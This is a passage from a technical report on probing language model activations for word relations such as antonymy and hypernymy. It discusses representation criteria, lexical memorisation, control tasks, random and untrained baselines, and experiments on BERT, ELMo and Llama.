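| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Total | | | 350 | | 650 |

Layer A has the shorter code because its probe needs fewer examples. Voita and Titov found a similar but smaller difference in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes for parts of speech were 97.5% accurate on its first layer after the stored vectors and 97.3% accurate on the second, but their codes were 96,000 and 115,000 bits long. Training the probes from different random starting points could change which layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

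They also tested a task closer to word relations, in which the probe had to recognise, for example, that *herbs* are the instrument in a sentence about a shaman curing someone with herbs. On ELMo's first layer, the probe reached 75% accuracy with a code of 8,800 bits. When they replaced all the weights above the stored vectors with random ones, accuracy fell only to 69%, but the code grew to 11,800 bits.

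A short code shows that the probe learned some regularity from few examples, but that regularity may not be the relation. If *animal* is nearly always a hypernym in the dataset, a probe can learn that and shorten the code without comparing the two words in each pair.

### When the model uses the relation

All these measures describe what a probe can do with the activations. Showing that the model uses the information requires a counterfactual test of what the rest of the model does with them. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes roughly this test, which is whether reducing the information about a property in the activations, with everything else unchanged, would make the model's output worse in the way one would expect from losing that information.

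The last condition matters because almost any damage to a model makes its output worse. In Harding's example, a model assigns a probability of 99% to *is* and 1% to *are* as the next word after "the man with the children". If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, removing it should make the two words about equally likely. A shift from *is* to *was* would not show that the model used this information. Similarly, a model that loses information about antonymy should start to confuse *cold* with *warm* as the opposite of *hot*, rather than make an unrelated error such as answering in French.

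A toy network shows how far use and decodability can come apart. It decides whether two size words are antonyms. At some layer, its activation has three numbers. The first, a, is 1 if the first word means "large" and −1 if it means "small", and b does the same for the second word. The third, c, is 1 for antonyms and −1 for synonyms, left over from an earlier step. The next layer ignores c and computes

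score = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) − 1

The network answers "antonyms" if the score is positive. It needs only two hidden units of the kind found in an ordinary MLP.

| Pair | a | b | c | Score | Score with c set to 0 | Score with a reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big, large | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| tiny, small | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| big, small | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
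| tiny, large | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe can reach 100% accuracy by reading c, even though c has no effect on the network's answer. The network gets its answer from a and b, which together determine the relation. Without c, a linear probe could get at most three of the four pairs right, because a and b form the same XOR pattern as the robin and hammer puzzle. The network would still answer every pair correctly. One could reasonably say that this layer has only the inputs from which the next layer computes the relation, but a linear probe on a and b alone would still miss information that the network uses to recognise antonyms.

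The toy network also shows how an intervention can mislead. A researcher who found c with a linear probe and set it to zero would see no change in the output, and might conclude that the network does not use antonymy. To guard against this, Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the model. Since the next layer here is nonlinear, those probes should include nonlinear ones, which could still recover the relation from a and b. Nobody has a complete method for deciding which probes qualify, and Harding leaves this open.

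Setting a to zero instead gives every pair a score of 0, midway between the two answers, as expected if the network had lost the relation. But it also removes the size of the first word, so the network would also fail a question about that word alone. The intervention therefore doesn't meet the condition that everything else stays unchanged. In a real model, an intervention that has no effect can also be misleading, because later layers may have a backup route to the same answer.

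### When the activations represent the relation

Calling something a representation usually implies that it can be wrong, as a map is when it shows a street that does not exist. Some definitions of information do not allow for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information allows errors in individual cases because it is an average over many.

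Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property across the inputs of some task:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe on held-out data can show.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

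Activations that carry no information about antonymy for any pair of words don't represent antonymy, so they can't misrepresent it. If they generally do carry this information, they misrepresent a particular pair of antonyms when the rest of the model processes the activations for that pair as it would those for synonyms.

This suggests checking whether a probe makes the same errors as the model. Suppose a probe and the model's answers are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 40 pairs. If both are wrong on 150, and usually give the same wrong relation, the probe may have found something that influences the model's answers. In the toy network, a probe that found only c would fail this check if c were sometimes wrong, because the network would still answer those pairs correctly.

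Errors shared by the probe and the model are still weak evidence on their own. Both may have difficulty with rare words, for unrelated reasons. Some apparent errors also come from the labels. If WordNet links two nouns as antonyms but most speakers disagree, a probe and a model that both match the speakers' judgment will both be marked wrong.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes taking an input on which the model fails and changing the activations so that suitable probes give the correct label, while their outputs for other properties stay the same. The researcher then checks whether the model's output improves as expected. In one hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because its activations misrepresent *waltzes* as a verb, changing them to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence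 as grammatical. For a word relation, the researcher could take a pair of antonyms that the model labels as synonyms, change the activations so that the probes indicate antonymy, and check whether the model then labels the pair as antonyms.

### Objections to the account

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from the railway station to one shopping centre. Similarly, a representation of antonymy should help to explain how a model completes "the opposite of hot is", detects that two sentences contradict each other, and answers a direct question about whether two words are opposites. Harding's criteria could require a separate verdict for each of these tasks. Yetman instead requires that the information enable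 robust behaviour related to the property in general, and that the internal state play a causal role in producing that behaviour. A probe trained and tested on one kind of prompt gives little evidence that a model meets this more demanding standard.

Yetman also rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding holds that representation helps to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman objects that a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that has every other road wrong, and that a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for when a model has beliefs, also finds a separate criterion of misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. The map examples weaken the check on shared errors, since a model could misread correct activations or reach the right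 answer despite wrong ones. They are less damaging to the criterion itself, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Harding accepts that misrepresentation will not always make the output worse.

A more serious difficulty for word relations is that properties often occur together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga found that antonyms usually share sentences more often than expected by chance, so to show that a model uses antonymy, a researcher has to change the information about antonymy without changing the information about how often the two words share a sentence. Harding suggests running the interventions on inputs that have one property without the other. Here, these would include synonyms that often occur together, such as *null* and *void*, and opposites that rarely do. If no intervention can separate the two properties, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the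 activations represent.

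## Experiments that check whether the probe learned words instead of relations

A probe can label unseen word pairs correctly without comparing the two words. For example, it can learn that pairs ending in *animal* are nearly always hypernym pairs. This is called lexical memorisation, where the classifier learns to predict the label from a particular word in a particular slot, whatever the other word is. Researchers were already testing for it in 2015, on static embeddings.

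### Five datasets of word pairs

Levy and colleagues, who explained why concatenation probes lack the x·y term, also ran experiments on five datasets of word pairs. Each pair has a label for whether the first word, x, entails the second, y, as *cat* entails *animal*. Some datasets also count looser relations as entailment, such as the one between *chair* and *legs*.

They first divided the pairs at random, so test pairs could contain words from training pairs. One classifier received only the identity of y, as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word, so it had no information about x or the meaning of y. They then added word vectors built from Wikipedia and retrained the classifier.

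Next they split the vocabulary instead of the pairs. They assigned each word to either the training set or the test set and discarded pairs with one word from each. This is a lemma-disjoint split, apart from the details of how one counts word forms. On this split they compared the best trained classifier with plain cosine similarity and with a one-word baseline that had only the vector of y.

The table gives F1 scores for accepting true pairs. Four datasets are listed by their first author's name. The second column gives the F1 score of a rule that accepts every pair, calculated from the share of true pairs in each complete dataset.

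| Dataset | Accept every pair | Shared words: identity of y | Shared words: identity of y plus vectors | No shared words: vector of y | No shared words: best trained classifier | No shared words: cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | .46 | .346 | .437 | .375 | .408 | .461 |
| BLESS | .17 | .960 | .960 | .637 | .665 | .197 |
| Baroni | .67 | .638 | .802 | .663 | .774 | .788 |
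| Turney | .70 | .644 | .747 | .649 | .696 | .642 |
| Levy | .14 | .302 | .370 | .324 | .324 | .231 |

On BLESS, using the word vectors gave no improvement over knowing only the identity of y, the second word in each pair. The dataset makes memorisation easy because a few general words are the hypernym in many pairs. Shwartz and colleagues later used 90% of the dataset, in which 1,185 hypernym pairs had only 129 different second words, or about nine pairs per word.

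When the training and test sets shared no words, the best score on BLESS fell to .665, but a classifier given only y still reached .637. This classifier could not have memorised the test words, so it must have learned what category words have in common. Levy and colleagues checked this with vectors in which each number stands for one neighbouring word. The strongest clues included *other* just before y and *such* just after it, as in "other animals" and "animals such as". In a dataset of medical terms, *psychosomatic* before y was a strong clue because it identifies the word *symptom*.

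The best classifier beat the one-word baseline by less than five points on four of the five datasets. This small gap is weak evidence on Kotlerman and Turney, where neither the classifier nor the baseline beat the rule that accepts every pair. It is much stronger evidence on BLESS and Levy, where that rule scores very low. On Baroni, the exception, the first word clearly helped, but cosine similarity did better still. The false pairs in that dataset are true pairs with their words shuffled, so most of them are unrelated, and a measure of relatedness is enough to reject them.

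### Match error

To test directly whether a classifier compares the two words, Levy and colleagues paired the first word of one true pair in the test data with the second word of another, producing mismatches such as *banana* and *animal*. They called the share of mismatches a classifier accepts its match error, and compared it with recall, the share of true pairs it accepts.

Across all their classifiers and datasets, the best-fitting line was

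match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the mismatches. This is expected, given the proof that concatenation and difference probes cannot match words. With the kernel that includes x·y, the factor fell to 0.618, so the same classifier would still accept about 49% of the mismatches.

### A larger training set and the same failure

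Shwartz and colleagues repeated the lemma-disjoint test and found no dramatic fall in performance. They suspect that the earlier fall came partly from a shortage of training data. If half of the words are test words, about a quarter of the pairs have two training words, a quarter have two test words, and the other half have one of each and must be discarded. Shwartz and colleagues used a smaller test vocabulary, so they discarded only about 30% of the pairs and trained on roughly 63%. Their task was also easier in one respect, since they separated hypernyms from one other relation at a time.

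They attribute the high scores to the classifier learning regions of the vector space. For example, *device* was in the BLESS training data and *appliance* in the test data. The two words have similar vectors and both are typical hypernyms, so a classifier that has learned about one will accept the other. A lemma-disjoint split prevents a probe from memorising individual test words, but not from learning that a neighbourhood of words tends to have a certain label.

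The classifier accepted most of the mismatched pairs described earlier. Adding them to the test set lowered its average precision over the 100 top-ranked pairs from .995 to .575, where 1 would mean that all 100 were true. A formula that combines cosine similarity with a measure of shared contexts, and isn't trained on labels, did worse than the classifier on the original data, but its score rose from .818 to .882 with the mismatches added. Unlike the classifier, which had learned individual words, the formula compares the two words in each pair.

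### A trained probe on BERT

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues applied similar checks to BERT in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020). They paired nouns that have only one sense in WordNet with nine hypernyms: *bird*, *insect*, *fish*, *vehicle*, *tool*, *building*, *tree*, *flower* and *vegetable*. Each word of a pair appeared in its own sentence from Wikipedia. For false pairs, they used a wrong hypernym from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects), so *robin* might be paired with *fish* but not with *vehicle*.

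Their nonlinear probe passed both activations, their difference and their elementwise product through a hidden layer of 300 units, so it could in principle match the words.

The experiment tested the probe on hyponyms that were absent from its training data, paired with hypernyms that either had occurred in training or were also new. In half of the pairs, the second word was a true hypernym of the first, so guessing would score 50%.

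| Input to the probe | Accuracy, hypernyms seen in training | Accuracy, both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.36% | 47.48% |
| Best static embeddings, both words | 62.46% | 58.15% |
| BERT, both words | 92.81% | 58.48% |

The one-word baseline is near chance even when the probe has seen the hypernyms. The kind of simple lexical memorisation that worked on BLESS therefore can't explain the probe's score of 92.81%, so the probe must have used the hyponym too.

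The probe may instead have learned nine category detectors. For *bird*, it would learn which region of BERT's activations contains robins, wrens and the like, and accept a new word that falls in that region. It would learn another region for *tool*. The probe would need information about the hyponyms and a way to combine the two words, which its hidden layer provides, but it wouldn't need a general notion of "kind of". A detector for *bird* doesn't help with a category absent from training, which would explain the fall to 58.48%.

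The fall doesn't show that BERT lacks a general representation of hypernymy. The dataset had only nine hypernyms to divide between training and test data, so the probe had few examples from which to learn what all hypernyms have in common. It trained on roughly 6,000 to 8,000 items per run, but many were the same pairs in different sentences. Failure on new hypernyms would be much more informative with a dataset that had hundreds of them.

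### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe *can* memorise, while the one-word baseline shows whether a dataset rewards memorisation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea with parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

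They probed ELMo's first layer after the stored vectors. The MLP probe below has one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered this to 64.0% and reduced accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

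Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech. Voita and Titov's code lengths were still shorter for the first layer, because their measure doesn't penalise the use of word identity. Selectivity and code length measure different things, so neither ranking is simply the right one.

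### Control tasks for word pairs

For word relations, the closest equivalent is to assign a random relation to each second word. For example, every pair ending in *animal* might be labelled as antonyms and every pair ending in *tool* as synonyms. If a probe does well on new pairs with these second words, it can memorise a label for each second word. Researchers can repeat the test with first words. Random labels for whole pairs are less useful because a probe can't predict the label of a pair it has never seen. They only make sense if the same pair appears in both training and test data, in different sentences.

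Hewitt and Liang note that a control task has a ceiling, which depends on how many test words occur in the training data. If that share is s and there are K equally common labels, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)/K

If each word is given a random label, the highest accuracy a probe can be expected to reach depends on how many test words also appear in the training data. With five relations, it is 1.00 if all of them do, 0.60 if half do, and 0.20 if none do. On a lemma-disjoint split, none do. The random label of a test word is then independent of the training data, so a probe of any size predicts it with probability 1/K, where K is the number of relations. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones, becomes accuracy minus chance and adds no information beyond the accuracy itself.

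*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, leaves out control tasks for this reason. Subtracting control scores can even be misleading. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some probes predict statistics of word sequences and are scored by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. No test sequence occurred in training, so the control scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score.

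A chance-level control on a lemma-disjoint split also doesn't show whether the probe relies on regions such as the one that contains *device* and *appliance*. A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) could be adapted to test this, though it was designed for a quite different problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model answered directly, and their probe predicted which activations would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect position. They therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels.

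AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 and the shuffled control averaged 0.55, so position explained only a small part of the result.

For word pairs, one can shuffle the labels among pairs that share a second word. Suppose *animal* is the second word in ten pairs, seven labelled "hypernym" and three "unrelated". Shuffling keeps those counts, but *robin* and *animal* may now be labelled "unrelated". A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn that *animal* usually means "hypernym" and be right about 70% of the time on these pairs. To do better on the real labels, a probe has to use the first word.

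This control still works on a lemma-disjoint split if the researcher shuffles the training and test data separately. A control probe can apply what it learns about *device* to *appliance*, so its score includes the effect of regions of similar words. If every second word has only one label, shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero, as it should be, because the second word alone determines the label. The researcher should repeat the procedure for the first word. Even then, a probe could beat both controls by adding up separate clues from the two words, so the researcher still needs to test it on mismatched pairs.

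### An objection to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. Li and colleagues tested this by assigning random tags to words and comparing probes on trained GPT-2 with the same probes on GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both models. It fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression and from 69.58% to 45.71% for an MLP.

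Control accuracy fell most for the paper's own method, which trains vectors to place before the text and lets the model produce the label. It went from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the random model. The method learned almost nothing on the random model, even though its selectivity on the trained model, the lowest of the three methods, would suggest that it learns the most by itself.

The objection holds when control accuracy is used to measure the probe alone. It is weaker against selectivity measured on one set of activations, because the real-task and control scores then depend on the same activations. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relies on some activations making words easier to memorise than others. Low selectivity does not mean that the information is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, two probes for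 grammatical structure had negative selectivity throughout training because word identity was easier to read than the structure, but their selectivity still rose steadily.

### Random vectors

Replacing the activations with random vectors shows how well a probe does without any information from the model. If every occurrence of a word gets a new random vector, the probe can learn only how common each label is. But if a word keeps the same vector every time it occurs, the probe can also recognise words and memorise their labels.

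Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained an MLP to identify which word of a WordNet pair is the hypernym. Its AUROC was .916 with concatenated word2vec vectors and .500 with random vectors. According to the paper, the random vectors gave the probe access only to the label proportions, so this baseline did not test for lexical memorisation.

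The probe may have memorised words, because the training data excluded the test pairs but not the test words. The researchers included each pair in both orders to discourage this. That balances the labels, but *direction* is the hypernym of *north* in either order, so the probe could still learn which words are usually hypernyms. Training a probe on a fixed random vector for each word would have shown how much of the .916 score could come from such regularities.

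Another control is to shuffle the real activations so that each is assigned to a different example, as *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) does for its random baseline. Shuffling across the whole dataset removes both the relation and the clues from single words. A better test for memorisation is to shuffle only among pairs with the same second word, which removes the relation but keeps the clues from that word.

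### Untrained models

Probes can do surprisingly well even on untrained models, whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends testing any finding about a trained network against randomised versions of that network.

There are at least two ways to randomise a transformer. One can randomise all the weights, including the stored vectors of the tokens, or keep the trained vectors and randomise the layers above them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses both in its study of another method for interpreting activations.

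For word relations, the two versions test different explanations. With random stored vectors and a lemma-disjoint split, a new word that has its own token gets a vector unrelated to any training word's, so a probe should score at chance. If it doesn't, it is probably using shared pieces of words or the length of the prompt. With trained stored vectors, the probe can also use the information about each word in those vectors. The difference between the probe's score in this version and its score on the trained model comes from what the layers learned.

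Hewitt and Liang's version kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top of them. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on this network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training the layers. Selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

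Random versions of more recent models also score well above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for individual features in small sets of the numbers that make up an activation. Its detectors scored .801 on trained Qwen 3.5-4B and .608 on a random version, and .844 and .679 on Mistral 7B, where chance is .50. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that remain after the random layers. It used only one random version of each model, so its results don't show how much the score varies between random versions. If it had used 99, a trained model no better than the random ones would have had a one in a hundred chance of scoring highest.

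*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing a model with partly trained copies of itself, or with randomly rotated activations. Rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way and get the same score. Comparing the model with partly trained copies is more informative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, control scores changed little during training, so selectivity grew mostly because performance on the real tasks improved.

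Static embeddings from a separate system, such as fastText, are a stronger baseline than any random model because they contain real information about words. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, probes on BERT scored 30 points higher than probes on static embeddings when they had seen the hypernyms in training, but about the same when both words were new. Part of the 30-point gap may arise because each training pair appeared in several sentences. This gives a probe on BERT several different vectors to learn from, while a probe on static embeddings gets the same vector each time.

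### Part of speech, frequency and spelling

Diera and Scherp report that a probe can recover antonymy almost perfectly from Llama. Their training and test sets share no lemmas, so the probe cannot rely on memorised words. However, some clues are shared by many different words, and splitting the data by lemma does not remove them.

A probe can use part of speech to identify antonyms without detecting that the words are opposites. Many antonyms are adjectives, while WordNet's hypernyms are nouns and verbs. In an extreme case with five equally common classes, all antonyms would be adjectives and all other words would be nouns. A probe that detected only adjectives, and guessed among the other four classes when it found nouns, would get every antonym right and about a quarter of everything else. Its overall accuracy would be about 0.40, compared with 0.20 by chance.

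Spelling can also reveal the relation. If *happy* and *unhappy* are in the training data and *kind* and *unkind* are in the test data, the pairs share no lemma, but the probe can still use the prefix to identify antonyms. Similarly, a compound can contain its hypernym, as *steamboat* contains *boat*. The tokenizer may also split a word so that the model receives *un* or *boat* as a separate token.

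A classifier trained only on the text can measure how much accuracy such clues provide. For probes that detect unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains one logistic regression on word counts and another on characters, with the same data split as the probes. It uses the better result, which came from the character version, as the baseline. For word pairs, the equivalent would use short letter sequences from each word, each word's length and part of speech, and whether one word contains the other.

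A hypernymy probe could rely on word frequency, because general words are often more common than specific ones. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) note in *Probing with Noise* that many static embeddings partly encode frequency in vector length. In their later hypernym experiment, they kept each vector's length but randomised its direction, and the AUROC fell to .504 for word2vec and .500 for GloVe. Length alone was therefore nearly useless to the probe, but a vector's direction may also encode frequency.

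The most reliable solution is to match the pairs. For each antonym pair, the researcher picks a synonym pair and an unrelated pair with the same parts of speech, similar word frequencies and the same number of tokens, leaving out pairs whose words share a stem. The synonym pairs should also match the antonym pairs in how often their two words appear in the same sentence. If few pairs remain, reporting accuracy separately for pairs with and without a negative prefix is still useful.

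### Choosing and combining the controls

No single control removes all of these explanations.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma-disjoint split | The probe memorised individual words | Regions of similar words, prefixes, part of speech |
| One-word baseline, for each slot | One word is enough to predict the label | Separate clues from both words added together |
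| Mismatched pairs | The probe accepts any typical first and second word | Whether it detects the relation or just relatedness |
| Cosine similarity | The probe detects only relatedness | Clues from single words |
| Random label for each word | The probe has room to memorise words | Everything, on a lemma-disjoint split |
| Labels shuffled within each second word | Second words, or regions of them, predict the label | Clues from the first word |
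| Fixed random vector for each word | Word identity alone is enough | Anything that depends on similarity between words |
| Untrained model | Architecture, tokens or stored vectors are enough | Clues about single words that the layers learned |
| Static embeddings | Ordinary word vectors are enough | Differences in vector size and training data |
| Text-only classifier and matched pairs | Spelling, frequency or part of speech gives the answer | Any clue that nobody thought to include |

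A researcher could combine them as follows.

1. Assign words to training, development and test sets before building any pairs. Keep word families such as *kind* and *unkind* together, and discard pairs that cross between sets.
2. Use the same words in true and false pairs. If each second word occurs in one true and one false pair, a classifier that sees only that word gives both the same answer and is right exactly half the time.
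3. Include false pairs that are closely related in another way, such as *robin* and *fish*, and reversed pairs if the relation has a direction. Match all pairs for part of speech, frequency and number of tokens.
4. Run the text-only classifier and cosine similarity. If either scores well, repair the dataset before probing the model.
5. Train the real probe, both one-word baselines and the shuffled-label controls with the same settings. Choose the layer and the settings on the development set.
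6. Repeat the procedure on static embeddings, on fixed random vectors and on several untrained copies of the model.
7. Test once on the test set. Report accuracy for each relation, and recall next to match error. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling words rather than pairs, because pairs that share a word tend to be right or wrong together.

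## Evidence from words represented separately

When a model processes two words in separate texts, each activation reflects one word in its own sentence, so any comparison has to happen in the probe. A high score on unseen words would then mean that the positions of words in the model's activation space reflect the relation. Studies of this kind have mostly found low scores, or high scores that have other explanations.

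### Six relations between nouns

Cao and colleagues ran the strictest of these tests. Because SemCor marks the sense of each noun, *gym* and *building* form a hypernym pair in their data only if WordNet links the senses used in the two sentences. Besides the four relations in this report, they included meronymy (*leg* is a part of *body*) and holonymy (*body* is the whole that *leg* belongs to). A seventh class held 500,000 random pairs of unrelated words.

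To remove shortcuts, they dropped pairs whose words occur in the same sentence, and "synonyms" that are two forms of one word, such as *bird* and *birds*. They also kept each pair of senses in only one order. They divided the dictionary words into four groups, tested each probe on pairs from a group it had not seen, and repeated this with ten different divisions.

The bilinear probe received final-layer activations from three models. Llama 3.1 8B predicts the next token from the preceding text, while ModernBERT and LLaDA fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The table gives F1 scores minus the same probe's score on random vectors.

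| Relation of the second word to the first | Pairs of dictionary words | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 6,123 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 6,127 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonym | 546 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronym | 537 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 2,496 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 125 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
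| Unrelated | 493,500 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Before the subtraction, Llama's score for hypernyms was 0.49, so the random vectors alone gave about 0.24. Hypernymy is easier to decode from Llama's activations than from fastText's static embeddings. Synonymy is no easier to decode from Llama, and antonymy is very slightly easier to decode from fastText.

The antonym scores are based on only 125 pairs of dictionary words, which correspond to 137 pairs of senses. If a quarter of the words are held out for testing, only about one pair in sixteen has both words in the test set, which leaves about 8 antonym pairs to test on and 70 to train on. Repeating the experiment with other splits helps, but it reuses the same 125 pairs. With so few pairs, a difference of 0.01 between fastText and Llama is not worth explaining. Nouns are also poorly suited to studying antonymy, which is much more typical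 of adjectives, and many of WordNet's noun antonyms do not seem like opposites to speakers.

A lack of data doesn't easily explain the low synonym scores. Llama scored 0.27 on holonyms with about a fifth as many pairs of dictionary words as for synonyms. Synonyms are also difficult because the probe must separate them from antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms, which can be just as similar to the first word in the pair. Unrelated pairs are much easier to recognise because a lack of similarity is often sufficient.

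Cao and colleagues see the results as possible evidence against the view that a word's meaning can be learned entirely from its contexts. This seems too strong, because they tested only what a bilinear probe could extract from one set of activations, and they suggest trying nonlinear probes. Luisto's shallow neural network, for example, distinguished antonyms from synonyms well above chance on unseen words. With 16.8 million weights per relation, the bilinear probe may also have overfitted the few pairs it had. Diera and Scherp recovered antonymy almost perfectly from the same Llama model by putting both words in one prompt.

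The positive results for hypernyms also call for some caution. The random vectors control only for label proportions, and the experiment had no baseline in which the probe was given just one word of each pair. A probe could partly recognise hypernym pairs by learning that words like *object* are general, and hyponym pairs by learning that their second words are specific. Synonyms and antonyms offer no such clue, so it could explain some of the gap between the directed and the symmetric relations.

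### Reversing the pairs

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the probe's predictions match the direction of each relation. They counted a pair as correct only if the probe labeled it correctly in both orders. The probe had to label a hypernym pair "hypernym" in the original order and "hyponym" with the words swapped, and an antonym pair "antonym" in both orders.

No model's probe scored more than 0.18 above a probe on random vectors. Llama's margin was 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.17 for hyponyms, but only 0.05 for antonyms and 0.02 for synonyms. The Llama probe got both orders right for 25% of hypernym pairs, compared with about 7% for the probe on random vectors.

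These scores partly repeat the previous result, because a probe that rarely recognises antonyms in one order can't often recognise them in both. A more informative measure would be the proportion of pairs labelled correctly in one order that the probe also labels correctly in the other.

Low scores may also result from how the probe was trained. The training did not require its matrices to have the symmetries of the relations, and it included each pair of senses in only one order. A researcher could build those symmetries into the matrices. The probe would then handle direction correctly by design, and its accuracy on new words would show whether this structure fits the activations.

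### Longer chains of hypernyms

To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues trained their probe only on direct links, such as *robin*–*bird*, and tested it on pairs between two and nine links apart, such as *robin*–*animal*. The Llama probe scored more than 0.10 above the random probe up to six links, but fell below it for both hypernyms and hyponyms at nine links. Averaged over all distances, it scored 0.15 above the random probe for hypernyms and 0.12 above it for hyponyms. The fastText and LLaDA probes scored below the random probe on average.

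The raw averages are much higher, at 0.55 and 0.54 for Llama, but this test contained only hypernyms and hyponyms, in equal numbers, so a random answer of "hypernym" was right half the time. The random probe scored about 0.40.

The decline with distance suggests that the probe did not rely only on a scale of generality. If it had, distant pairs should have been easier, because *object* is further above *gym* than *building* is. Cao and colleagues suggest that the contexts matter. Sentences about gyms and buildings both tend to mention physical structures, while a sentence about objects in general may have nothing in common with one about a gym. The probe may therefore have labelled many distant pairs "unrelated". Limiting its choices to "hypernym" and "hyponym" would show whether the activations still indicate which word is more general.

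### The word or its sentence

An activation for *gym* contains information about both the word and the sentence around it. To find out which mattered more, Cao and colleagues removed either the word or its context and trained new probes. To remove the word, they masked it in ModernBERT and LLaDA, and for Llama they used the activation of the preceding token, which the model computes before it reaches the word. To remove the context, they changed the attention so that each token attended only to itself, or equally to every token.

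For hypernyms, removing the word lowered Llama's F1 score by 0.17 on average, and removing the correct context lowered it by only 0.06. In ModernBERT and LLaDA the context mattered more, with losses of 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the word. (One passage in the paper states the preferences the other way round, but its tables, abstract and conclusion all agree with these figures.)

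On the longer chains, Llama did slightly better without the correct context, by 0.07 for hypernyms. This fits the idea that the sentences around distant pairs mislead the probe. It also means Llama's result depends largely on information about individual words, which a static embedding could in principle also contain.

Using the last layer may have lowered the scores. Llama uses its final activation at *gym* to predict the token after *gym*, so an earlier layer might encode more information about the word itself. Cao and colleagues examined other layers in an appendix, but their main results all use the last layer.

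### Earlier probes on BERT

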